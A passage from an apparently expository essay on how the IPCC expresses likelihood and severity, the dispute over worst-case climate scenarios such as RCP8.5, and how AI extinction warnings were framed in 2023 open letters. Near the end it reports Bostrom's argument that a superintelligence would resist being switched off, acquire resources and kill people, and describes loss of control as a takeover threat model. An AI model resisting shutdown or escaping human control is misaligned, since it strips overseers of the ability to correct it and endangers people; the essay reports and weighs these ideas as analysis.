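The table puts severity and certainty in separate columns, and confidence falls as severity rises. The Met Office attributes the low confidence in the last row to uncertain projections of sea level at higher warming. A reader who ignored low-confidence findings would miss the most serious row. The scale ends at "very high" and has no colour for the collapse of civilization or for extinction, so it can't be used to decide whether climate change belongs in either category.

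Deciding where yellow becomes red requires judging what counts as serious, and governments have disagreed about it. The 2007 report discussed the reasons for concern in its text but left out the embers diagram, which some governments considered too subjective. In 2009 Joel Smith and co-authors, several of whom had worked on the 2007 report, published an updated version in a scientific journal. It placed serious risks at lower temperatures than the 2001 diagram had. The IPCC included the diagram in its own reports again in 2014.

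The panel's other term for severity is "key risk". The 2022 report on impacts identified more than 120 key risks and grouped them under eight headings, including food security, health, and peace and mobility. The criteria were the size of the harm, its likelihood, its timing and people's ability to respond. "Key risk" therefore combines severity and probability, whereas "catastrophic" and "existential", strictly used, describe severity alone. According to IPCC guidance from 2021, the use of "risk" itself had not been fully consistent between working groups or from one assessment to the next.

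The Sixth Assessment also gave the name "low-likelihood, high-impact" to outcomes whose probability is low or poorly known but whose effects could be very large. For example, the IPCC judges climate sensitivity very likely to be between 2 and 5 °C, and treats anything outside that range as a low-likelihood outcome. Under very high emissions, the likely rise in sea level by 2100 is at most about a metre, but the IPCC could not rule out a rise approaching two metres because it did not understand ice sheets well enough. In 1987, Maumoon Abdul Gayoom had said a two-metre rise would be the death of a nation.

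The summary of the 2022 impacts report calls sea-level rise an existential threat to some small islands and low-lying coasts, and assigns the claim medium confidence. It does not apply the term to humanity as a whole.

### Does caution become understatement?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued that climate scientists were "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed studies that compared earlier projections with later observations, and found that the IPCC's physical scientists had underestimated some important changes and that overestimates were less common. They attributed this to the culture of science, in which restraint and moderation are virtues and a dramatic conclusion can look unprofessional.

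The right way to test this charge is to check projections against what happened. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019) offer more indirect evidence in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*. They counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the 2013 report on physical science. In its summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "very high confidence" and "virtually certain", never made up more than 8% in any part of the report that they compared. They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how widely scientists agree that humans are warming the planet.

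The count shows that the report sounds uncertain, but not that it understates anything, since authors with moderate evidence ought to write "medium confidence". The count also misses most of what the authors were surest of, because Mastrandrea and colleagues allow them to state findings without a qualifier when the evidence is overwhelming. And a single fact can be accompanied by many uncertain statements about its details. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues point out that the 2013 summary stated as a fact that human and natural influences on the earth's energy balance together had a warming effect. It then rated ten separate contributions to that effect, six of them with low or medium confidence.

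Caution about certainty can make severe outcomes look more probable. A "very likely" range leaves at most a 10% chance of values outside it, while a "likely" range leaves up to a third. The 2013 report changed its estimate of greenhouse warming from "very likely" to "likely", which left more room for both stronger and weaker warming.

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues suspect that opponents of climate science have made the IPCC more cautious by seizing on its uncertain statements, a process the researchers call "seepage". They cite a comparison that found the panel's prose more cautious and less emotional than that of a rival group organised by the Heartland Institute, an American think tank that attacks climate science. Seepage could explain this difference, but so could the usual conventions of scientific writing, just as well.

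Governments have a more direct influence, because their delegates approve each summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes the session of July and August 2021. Saudi Arabia's delegate objected to "unequivocally" in the sentence about human influence. The compromise kept the word but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land". The delegate also preferred "main" to "dominant", arguing that "dominant" was not a calibrated term. Germany sought stronger wording and asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The IPCC authors answered that natural variation could hide the difference for a time.

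None of these exchanges changed a finding much. The stronger effect may come before the meeting, when authors who expect a long dispute keep a finding out of the summary and leave it in the main report, which gets less scrutiny. Findings can also be left out for scientific reasons. The 2007 report did not assess the rapid flow of ice from the polar ice sheets. It noted the omission, but readers who took only the numbers got a projection without one of the main ways the sea could rise faster. The IPCC's omissions are therefore stronger evidence of understatement than its adjectives. The 2010 guidance partly addressed such omissions by encouraging authors to report the improbable ends of a range as well as the middle.

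The panel's worst known error is a good argument for caution. The 2007 report gave a likelihood of more than 90% to the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035, roughly three centuries too early, and opponents used that one mistake to attack all of the panel's work. An organisation whose reports 195 governments are supposed to accept probably loses more from a single exaggeration than from several understatements. Another reason for caution, from Mastrandrea and colleagues, is that groups of experts tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. But understatement also harms people. *Uncertainty* notes that a levee built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise is very different from one built for the top.

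### What readers make of "unlikely"

The IPCC prints its likelihood table in every report, but that doesn't ensure people read the terms as intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave people sentences from the 2007 report and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. People's answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions, even when they had the guidelines in front of them.

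*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a much larger, later study, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. Each participant read eight IPCC sentences and estimated the probabilities they described. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Some participants saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and their estimates were closer to the official meanings in every sample. Putting the number in the sentence seems to help readers much more than a table elsewhere in the report.

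Budescu also argues that the IPCC defines its extreme terms too narrowly. Definitions based on how Americans use the words in daily life matched about 40% of British and Australian answers, compared with 26% for the official definitions.

Readers take the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than intended. This makes well-established findings sound less certain, but it also makes a disaster described as "very unlikely" sound more probable than the IPCC judges it to be, which critics of the IPCC's caution rarely mention.

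Phrases that convey similar probabilities can lead readers to different conclusions. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) compared "unlikely" with affirmative phrases such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one, 481 UK residents saw either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". Those who saw "unlikely" put the probability slightly higher, at 24% against 19%. But when asked to complete a sentence about a possible flood, 97% of them chose a reason why it would not happen, against 20% of the other group, a very large effect (φ = 0.78, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). They were also more inclined to think that the scientist who used the phrase disagreed with colleagues (48% against 22%, φ = 0.31) and to take the phrase to describe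 a rise in sea level that no model had produced (60% against 11%, φ = 0.53).

Another experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines. Participants thought more scientists would agree with a forecast when it used the affirmative phrase. The difference was large for a forecast of higher temperatures in Australia (1.17 standard deviations) but much smaller for one of less rain in Africa (0.21). In a further test, 802 people each read one of four versions of a forecast attributed to the IPCC.

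| Wording | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | Participants who focused on 3 °C happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely global warming will reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability global warming will reach 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

The wording accounted for about 11% of the variation in perceived agreement but made no significant difference to how concerned people were. In the next experiment, with 873 people, the difference in concern was significant, and "unlikely" lowered concern about both temperature and rainfall, so the effect on concern remains uncertain. That experiment also found that wording affected perceived agreement less when the forecast was for more warming than participants already expected. A better phrase may therefore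 help least with the most extreme outcomes.

If researchers put the chance of a disaster at 20%, the IPCC's scale calls it "unlikely", since 20% is too high for "very unlikely". Death from one turn of Russian roulette, a one-in-six chance, is also "unlikely". If the disaster would displace 50 million people, the expected number displaced is 10 million at a 20% chance and one million at a 2% chance, but the scale allows "unlikely" for both. The experiments suggest that readers who saw the word used for a 20% chance would estimate the probability fairly close to 20%, but would think mainly of reasons why the disaster won't happen and doubt that scientists agree about it.

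Authors can avoid this within the existing rules. Mastrandrea and colleagues already prefer a specific probability or range to a word whenever the evidence allows one, and "a 20% chance" is clearer than "unlikely". Where only a broad range is possible, "a small probability (10–33%)" would follow both Budescu's advice and that of Juanchich and colleagues. Instead, authors usually describe the outcome they expect. Juanchich and colleagues found "likely" about 26 times as often as "unlikely" in the Sixth Assessment's physical-science report. Each such sentence may be accurate, but it focuses on the middle of the range and leaves readers to work out the remaining third of the probability for themselves.

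### Assessing AI without a scale

The nearest equivalent in AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit of governments at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. The advisers comment on drafts, but Bengio and the other writers decide the final text. Governments do not approve it line by line, as they do an IPCC summary.

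The first full edition, of January 2025, describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. It reports a broad consensus that the systems of the time were not capable of this, but wide disagreement about the following several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so great. The second edition, of February 2026, again said that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but added that they were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Experts still disagreed about the probability.

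Neither edition has a table that ties words to percentages, and neither gives a probability for loss of control. The IPCC's own rules would probably produce no number either, so the omission may not reflect the caution that critics see in the IPCC. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, IPCC authors must report only that. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid them to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Unlike the IPCC, the AI report has no scale of severity. The 2025 edition mentions that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, but it has nothing like the burning embers to show how the danger might grow as systems become more capable.

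In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It has 40 members, and its annual report, like the IPCC's reports, is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The resolution calls for assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts but does not single out loss of control. It lets the members choose their own terms for expressing certainty. The IPCC's three working groups did not adopt a common set of terms until their fifth assessment.

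## Is the worst climate case studied too little or too much?

In August 2022, Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers, and therefore the IPCC, had neglected the worst climate outcomes. That October, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) replied in the same journal that scientists already overemphasised catastrophic scenarios. Each side supported its case by counting what appears in IPCC reports.

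### From a warmer planet to a catastrophe

Kemp and colleagues begin with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists know it only roughly, and very high values are more probable than very low ones, a pattern statisticians call heavy-tailed. Even if future greenhouse gas emissions were known, warming could still far exceed the central estimate.

Natural feedbacks may also add to the warming. Thawing permafrost releases methane and carbon dioxide, and drought and fire release carbon from the Amazon, yet climate models often omit these processes. Passing one tipping point can also make passing another more likely, which Kemp and colleagues call a "tipping cascade". In their most dramatic example, the breakup of a type of low cloud adds about 8 °C of warming in simulations. This happens at a carbon dioxide concentration that the atmosphere could approach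 by the end of the century. They admit that such effects are still largely speculative.

Kemp and colleagues report that in the four regions that grow the most maize, the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. By about 2070, some 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in already fragile states. Kemp and colleagues fear a "synchronous failure", in which shortages, debts and conflicts in several countries make one another worse, as bank failures did in 2007–2008. Warming could also leave humanity unable to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

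The last premise is that the worst case has been studied too little. Researchers who searched the text of IPCC reports found that warming of 3 °C or more got less coverage than its likelihood would justify, and that the reports had shifted over time towards 2 °C and below. In a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 9% discussed the more extreme effects or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. None of the IPCC's fourteen special reports had covered catastrophic climate change, and Kemp and colleagues asked for one that did. They blame the neglect partly on the Paris Agreement, which made 1.5 and 2 °C the natural temperatures to study, and partly on scientists' fear of seeming alarmist.

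The argument gets weaker as it moves from physics to society. The maize figures are alarming, but a harvest that shrinks by a tenth is far less serious than the fall of a government, and Kemp and colleagues cite no study that traces each step from a given temperature to a global collapse. They would probably agree, since they complain that hardly anyone has attempted such a study. Their argument is enough to justify the research, but not to establish how worried people should be.

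### Is the tail as heavy as they thought?

Kemp and colleagues attribute to the IPCC an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. This figure looks wrong because it fits badly with the panel's own ranges. The paper correctly reports the Sixth Assessment's best estimate of 3 °C and its likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C.

The likely range leaves at most about a third of the probability outside it, and the very likely range, 2 to 5 °C, leaves at most a tenth. If those maximums are split equally between the high and low sides, the chance of a value above 4 °C is about 17% and the chance of one above 5 °C is about 5%. The chance of more than 4.5 °C would then be between those two, at perhaps 9%. The split could be unequal, so 18% isn't strictly impossible, but at least 8% would have to fall in the half degree between 4.5 and 5 °C, because at most 10% can lie above 5 °C.

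The premise still holds after the correction. The distribution is lopsided, because the very likely range extends two degrees above the best estimate and only one degree below it. But the upper tail is thinner than the paper suggests, probably by about half.

### The case that catastrophe gets too much attention

Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes, but argue that they already do so, using emissions scenarios that are not credible. RCP8.5 and its successor SSP5-8.5, the highest scenarios in the IPCC's last two assessments, account for about half of all scenario mentions in the panel's reports on impacts. Burgess and colleagues write that experts widely considered both implausible by 2022. They also reject SSP3-7.0, the scenario behind the figure of 2 billion people in extreme heat, because it describes a world that still relies heavily on coal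 in 2100 and has no climate policy.

Burgess and colleagues propose SSP2-4.5 as a more plausible high-end scenario. The IPCC expects it to produce between 2.1 and 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, and the economic projections they cite put the resulting loss at roughly 2 to 15% of that year's global GDP. Even in a pessimistic scenario for growth, income per person more than doubles in most countries by then. If income would otherwise rise from 100 to 200, a 15% loss would reduce it to 170, which is still much higher than today.

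That calculation is only as reliable as the models behind it, and Kemp and colleagues had already complained that such models leave out mass deaths, cascading crises and the long-term effects of extreme warming. A model that doesn't include wars or failed states can't show that warming won't cause them. Burgess and colleagues do call the projections highly uncertain, and say researchers should still explore unlikely global catastrophes under SSP2-4.5.

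They also argue that apocalyptic forecasts can do harm. Mistaken forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped persuade several governments to adopt forced sterilisation and abortion. China's one-child policy led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions, disproportionately of girls. Fascist movements have used fears of environmental disaster to oppose immigration and foreign aid. Burgess and colleagues also cite Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

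The population example is the strongest, because a mistaken forecast helped to justify cruelty on an enormous scale. Sri Lanka is a weaker example, since those who cite it acknowledge that the government was worried about pollution. Neither case shows that studying a disaster leads to coercion. The forecasters of overpopulation were overconfident, and their audience included governments willing to use force.

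### Insurance against several things going wrong

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accept that emissions as high as those in SSP3-7.0 or SSP5-8.5 look unlikely. But they say similar temperatures are still possible if the climate responds more strongly than expected, or if people go on emitting for longer. Most modelling misses the second possibility because it stops at 2100. Kemp and colleagues compare climate policy to insurance, which people buy for outcomes they don't expect.

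Their main criticism is that Burgess and colleagues confuse catastrophe with high temperature. They say overall risk depends on at least five things: emissions, the response of the climate, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. So moderate warming could be catastrophic for a fragile world. To illustrate, they suppose that each of the five has a 99% chance of not leading to catastrophe. If the five are independent, the chance that none does is 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

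The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. High emissions would not be catastrophic if the climate turned out to be insensitive to them and societies adapted well. If all five had to go wrong together, and were independent, the chance would be 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion. The true chance is presumably somewhere between these extremes, and the five are not independent, as Kemp and colleagues note. Their example shows why a forecast of emissions can't settle the matter, but it doesn't show whether 5% is a reasonable estimate.

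They respond to the danger of coercion by pointing to the 1980s research on nuclear winter, which encouraged disarmament and did not lead to dictatorship. They add that soothing misinformation can also produce bad policy, and that deliberation by citizens would be a safeguard against dangerous responses. There are historical examples on both sides, and whether frightening research does good or harm seems to depend mostly on who uses it.

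### How both counts can be right

The most extreme scenarios can make up half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's impact reports while those reports neglect warming of 3 °C or more, because a scenario such as RCP8.5 is a path of emissions and concentrations over a century. A simulation that follows it passes through 1.5 and 2 °C before reaching 3 or 4 °C. A study of harvests in 2050 under SSP5-8.5 mentions the most extreme scenario but describes a world below 3 °C, because the scenario doesn't reach that level until about the 2060s.

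To find out what 2 °C of warming would do, scientists often take a high-emissions simulation, which warms quickly, and examine the years in which it passes 2 °C. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler (2026) points out that the US government's National Climate Assessment frequently uses this method, and that using it implies nothing about how likely any level of warming is. Someone searching papers for scenario names would count such an analysis as a use of the worst case, but would count it as a study of 2 °C if they searched for temperatures instead.

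The finding of neglect also depends on how likely 3 °C of warming is. Kemp and colleagues cited a range of 2.1 to 3.9 °C by 2100 for the course the world was then on. If the outlook for emissions improves, 3 °C becomes less likely, and the same amount of coverage seems closer to adequate.

Neither side was neutral, since Kemp co-wrote one of the text-mining papers and Burgess and colleagues drew on earlier work by Pielke and Ritchie. But the bigger problem is that neither count measures the main subject of *Climate Endgame*. A paper on fisheries under RCP8.5 may contain nothing about famine, war or the failure of states, and a paper on how drought affects a fragile government may mention no scenario. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answer a different critic, who had pointed to decades of relevant research on disasters. They accept that this research exists but say that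 little of it deals with human extinction, and that climate researchers rarely extend the analysis of extreme risks as far as extinction or collapse. Burgess and colleagues' count doesn't contradict this, because scientists could have been studying extreme emissions too much and social collapse too little.

### Why modellers dropped the highest scenario

Since then, climate modellers have abandoned the scenario that Burgess and colleagues objected to. Every six or seven years, modelling groups around the world run the same set of experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the IPCC draws on the results. In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of seven new scenarios for the project's seventh phase in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They write that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have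 become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends.

RCP8.5 had seemed more reasonable when its designers published it in 2011, after a decade in which global carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%. The "8.5" is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human activity would add to the earth's energy balance by 2100. According to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, the designers meant the scenario to lie near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, then grew more slowly. Over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5, a medium scenario.

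Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new scenarios, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that people have since made it implausible by slowing the growth of emissions. Critics already doubted it by 2017, when two scientists argued that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". The label "business as usual", which some research papers gave RCP8.5, was more clearly a mistake than the scenario itself, because it implied that this was what would happen without further action. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new design, says that the label was incorrect and that RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome.

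| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Best estimate of warming | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | Fifth (2013) | 4.3 °C in 2081–2100 | 3.2–5.4 °C (likely) |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth (2021) | 4.4 °C in 2081–2100 | 3.3–5.7 °C (very likely) |
| High | Seventh (in preparation) | 3.3 °C in 2100 | 2.5–4.4 °C |

The real drop is slightly larger than the table shows, because the older figures are twenty-year averages. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) puts the highest scenarios of the last three assessments at about 4.6 to 4.9 °C for 2100 itself. The new High scenario has about half the cumulative carbon dioxide emissions of its predecessors.

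The High scenario is still grim. Van Vuuren and colleagues wanted emissions "as high as plausible", so they imagined governments repealing climate policies and abandoning cooperation while renewable energy stops getting cheaper. Its 3.3 °C of warming is above the 3 °C that Kemp and colleagues use to mark "extreme climate change". The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from a consortium of modelling teams, adds that uncertainty about the climate means warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100. McSweeney and colleagues call the impacts of such a scenario "catastrophic", though they don't appear to mean that a quarter of humanity would die.

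The new scenarios can't show whether societies would survive that much warming. To avoid counting damage twice, the modellers leave the effects of climate change out of their projections of the economy and its emissions. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore judge the High scenario plausible only on the assumption that warming doesn't harm the society causing it, and they note that this assumption matters most for the hottest scenarios. If warming caused factories and governments to collapse, emissions would probably be lower than the scenario projects.

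### Why the middle did not move

Dropping the top scenario did little to change the most commonly expected outcome. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that the world is on course for 2.5 to 3 °C of warming. That expectation is based on the policies governments are carrying out and never depended on RCP8.5. The new Medium scenario keeps 2025 policies in place and ignores promises that no policy supports. Hausfather estimates that warming under Medium would reach 2 °C around 2050, 2.9 °C in 2100 and 3 °C around 2110. Van Vuuren and colleagues caution against treating Medium as the "most likely" scenario, since it is a benchmark for what current policies imply. They assign no probabilities to any of the seven scenarios and describe plausibility as a subjective judgement.

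The best case has become worse, with no scenario in the new set keeping warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century. The lowest peaks at around 1.8 °C before falling back. The range of scenarios has narrowed at both ends, so it is misleading to present the revision simply as good news.

### Can the worst case survive without the emissions?

Dessler argues that critics of RCP8.5 focus on emissions when they should focus on temperature, which causes most of the damage and depends only partly on emissions. He ran a simple climate model 841 times with the emissions from SSP2-4.5, the scenario Burgess and colleagues prefer. Each run used a different set of assumptions about how the climate responds, all consistent with the warming observed so far. In 0.5% of the runs, or about four, warming by 2100 exceeded the median result for SSP5-8.5, which is around 4 °C. Dessler concludes that the old scenario's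 temperatures are plausible even if its emissions are not, and that people assessing risks should not assume the worst case won't happen.

Dessler's conclusion is sound, but his figure of a 0.5% chance supports only a modest version of it, since the IPCC's scale classes that chance as "exceptionally unlikely". His runs also reach only the middle of the old scenario's range, whose upper end was 5.7 °C. The top of the new High scenario's range, 4.4 °C, is perhaps better evidence that 4 °C remains possible this century, though that scenario assumes governments abandon their climate policies. Dessler concedes that researchers could examine the worst case by running moderate emissions through highly sensitive models. He defends using the old scenarios mainly because few such studies exist.

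The new experiments may help here. In earlier rounds, modellers usually specified how much carbon dioxide would be in the air. This time, in most runs, they will specify emissions and let the models calculate how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorb. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect this to widen the range of results, because the models can include some of the feedbacks that Kemp and colleagues said were missing.

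Projections reach high temperatures more easily when they extend past 2100. Hausfather estimates that the Medium scenario has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150. Hausfather (2026), in *My new NYT op-ed on climate change risk*, urges readers to think about the odds of 2, 3 or 4 °C instead of a single expected figure. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, calls the use of 2150 a "Trojan Horse" for RCP8.5. He shows that the High scenario's total emissions by 2150 are essentially the same as those of RCP8.5 by 2100. He also quotes the scenario designers as saying that they separated the extensions beyond 2100 from the economic models, which are less useful that far ahead.

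Pielke is right that these extensions are not forecasts of policy, and a newspaper reader could easily miss that. But his objection applies only to the dates after 2100. Hausfather's other point, that emissions expected to cause just under 3 °C of warming could cause 4 °C if the climate is unusually sensitive, doesn't depend on the extensions. It is also reasonable to ask what would happen if emissions continued after 2100, as long as the answer includes that condition.

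### How RCP8.5 became a political target

American conservatives had attacked RCP8.5 well before modellers dropped it. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for a second Trump term, called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using "unrealistic climate scenarios" based on RCP8.5 from the first day. President Donald Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on 23 May 2025, lists federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 among examples of science presented "in a highly misleading manner". The order calls the scenario a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as burning more coal than the world can recover, and notes that scientists have warned against presenting it as likely.

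Van Vuuren would accept the last point. But the order faults agencies for using RCP8.5 to study a "higher" warming scenario, which is what the scenario's designers intended. Even Pielke, one of the scenario's best-known critics, joked in *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?* that the order's account of it might not reach even a "bronze standard". The objection about coal is also less decisive than it sounds. Total fossil fuel use in the new High scenario exceeds known reserves too, and its designers still consider it plausible because new technology or higher prices could make more deposits worth extracting.

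The order tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where they are otherwise pertinent to a decision. An engineer designing a dam could still be allowed to consider an improbable flood, but officials decide what is pertinent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), a fact sheet about the order, states the economic motive more openly. It says agencies used RCP8.5 to justify policies that "hamper the American energy industry".

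On 16 May 2026, about six weeks after the new scenarios appeared, Trump wrote "GOOD RIDDANCE!" on Truth Social. He claimed that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", and accused Democrats of promising for 15 years that climate change would destroy the planet. McSweeney and colleagues published their factcheck three days later. The IPCC, presumably the committee he meant, had made no such admission. It doesn't create or own the scenarios, and the modellers who create them treat its comments like any other reviewer's. A scenario describes what would follow from certain assumptions, so it can't be wrong in the way a forecast can.

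Several newspapers and websites repeated the mistake about the IPCC. The Australian claimed that scientists had "quietly scrapped" their "apocalyptic forecasts", although the designers had held two webinars and several rounds of review, some open to the public. In his post, Trump also treated a change in expected emissions as if it settled how much harm climate change could do. Lower emissions make 4 °C of warming less likely without changing how dangerous that much warming would be.

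The government then turned to the National Climate Assessment, which a 1990 law requires at least every four years and which informs much federal planning. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that the US Global Change Research Program proposed an amendment to the latest edition on 25 August 2026. According to Dessler, the amendment would essentially remove the references to RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. The public had 15 days to comment. In *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp (2026) agreed with the government that very high emissions are not expected, but asked it to withdraw the whole amendment and leave the question to the next assessment, with proper peer review.

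Dessler checked whether the assessment had presented the worst case as the expected one. He found 113 mentions of the two scenarios in 98 passages. The assessment describes the scenario as "very high" in 84 of these passages and as "high" in six. The other eight don't describe it in the sentence that mentions it. None of the passages calls it business as usual.

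## Who called AI an extinction risk, and what did critics answer?

Warnings that AI could destroy humanity began as thought experiments about machines that nobody had built, so they could not be checked against observations, as the RCP8.5 scenario could be checked against actual emissions. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the idea to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines dominating humanity, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take control. Bostrom described a more severe outcome in 2002, writing that the makers of the first superintelligence might mistakenly "give it goals that lead it to annihilate humankind", and that its intellectual advantage might give it the power to succeed.

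Bostrom later supported this with two claims. One is that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any aim, however trivial. The other is that a machine with almost any aim would have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips kills people without malice, either to stop them from turning it off or to use their bodies as raw material. If the argument is right, many badly chosen goals could lead to extinction, so those who accept it tend to start from extinction when they judge how severe the risk from AI is.

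In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat. But most people had not used a capable AI system until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

### From "loss of control" to "extinction"

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, was the first of two prominent public statements that year. The signatories, who eventually numbered more than 31,000, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They presented the dangers as questions, asking whether humans should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, and develop minds that might eventually replace them. The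 last question was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

That phrase is hard to place on a scale of severity, because people could lose control of their civilization and survive. A permanent loss of control would count as existential in the technical sense, but the letter's main text contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, Meyer (2023) wrote in Fortune that the signatories had warned of "potentially catastrophic effects on society". But the letter uses those words to describe other technologies that society had paused, such as human cloning. The comparison clearly implies that AI could be as bad, but the signatories did not say so directly.

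Four researchers whose work the letter cited objected within days. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they called the harms of AI "real and present" and attributed them to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

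The second statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the field's most eminent researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

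The organisers deliberately kept the statement to 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, told the New York Times that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies, while a menu of 30 proposed interventions "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such worries only in private. Its preamble gives a related aim of creating "common knowledge" that many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Experts who privately feared extinction could now see that others did too, and that those others also knew they were not alone.

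The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so a person who thought the chance of extinction was 1% could sign it alongside one who thought it was 50%. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not of the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but signers had agreed only that both dangers deserve priority, not that they are equally large.

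Two later appeals, both involving the Future of Life Institute, used different wording again.

| Appeal | Outcome it names | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilization, among other harms | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Human extinction | That the world treat the risk as a priority |
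| Letter with The Elders, a group of former statesmen and women, February 2024 | "Existential threats": climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI | Urgent action and long-term leadership |
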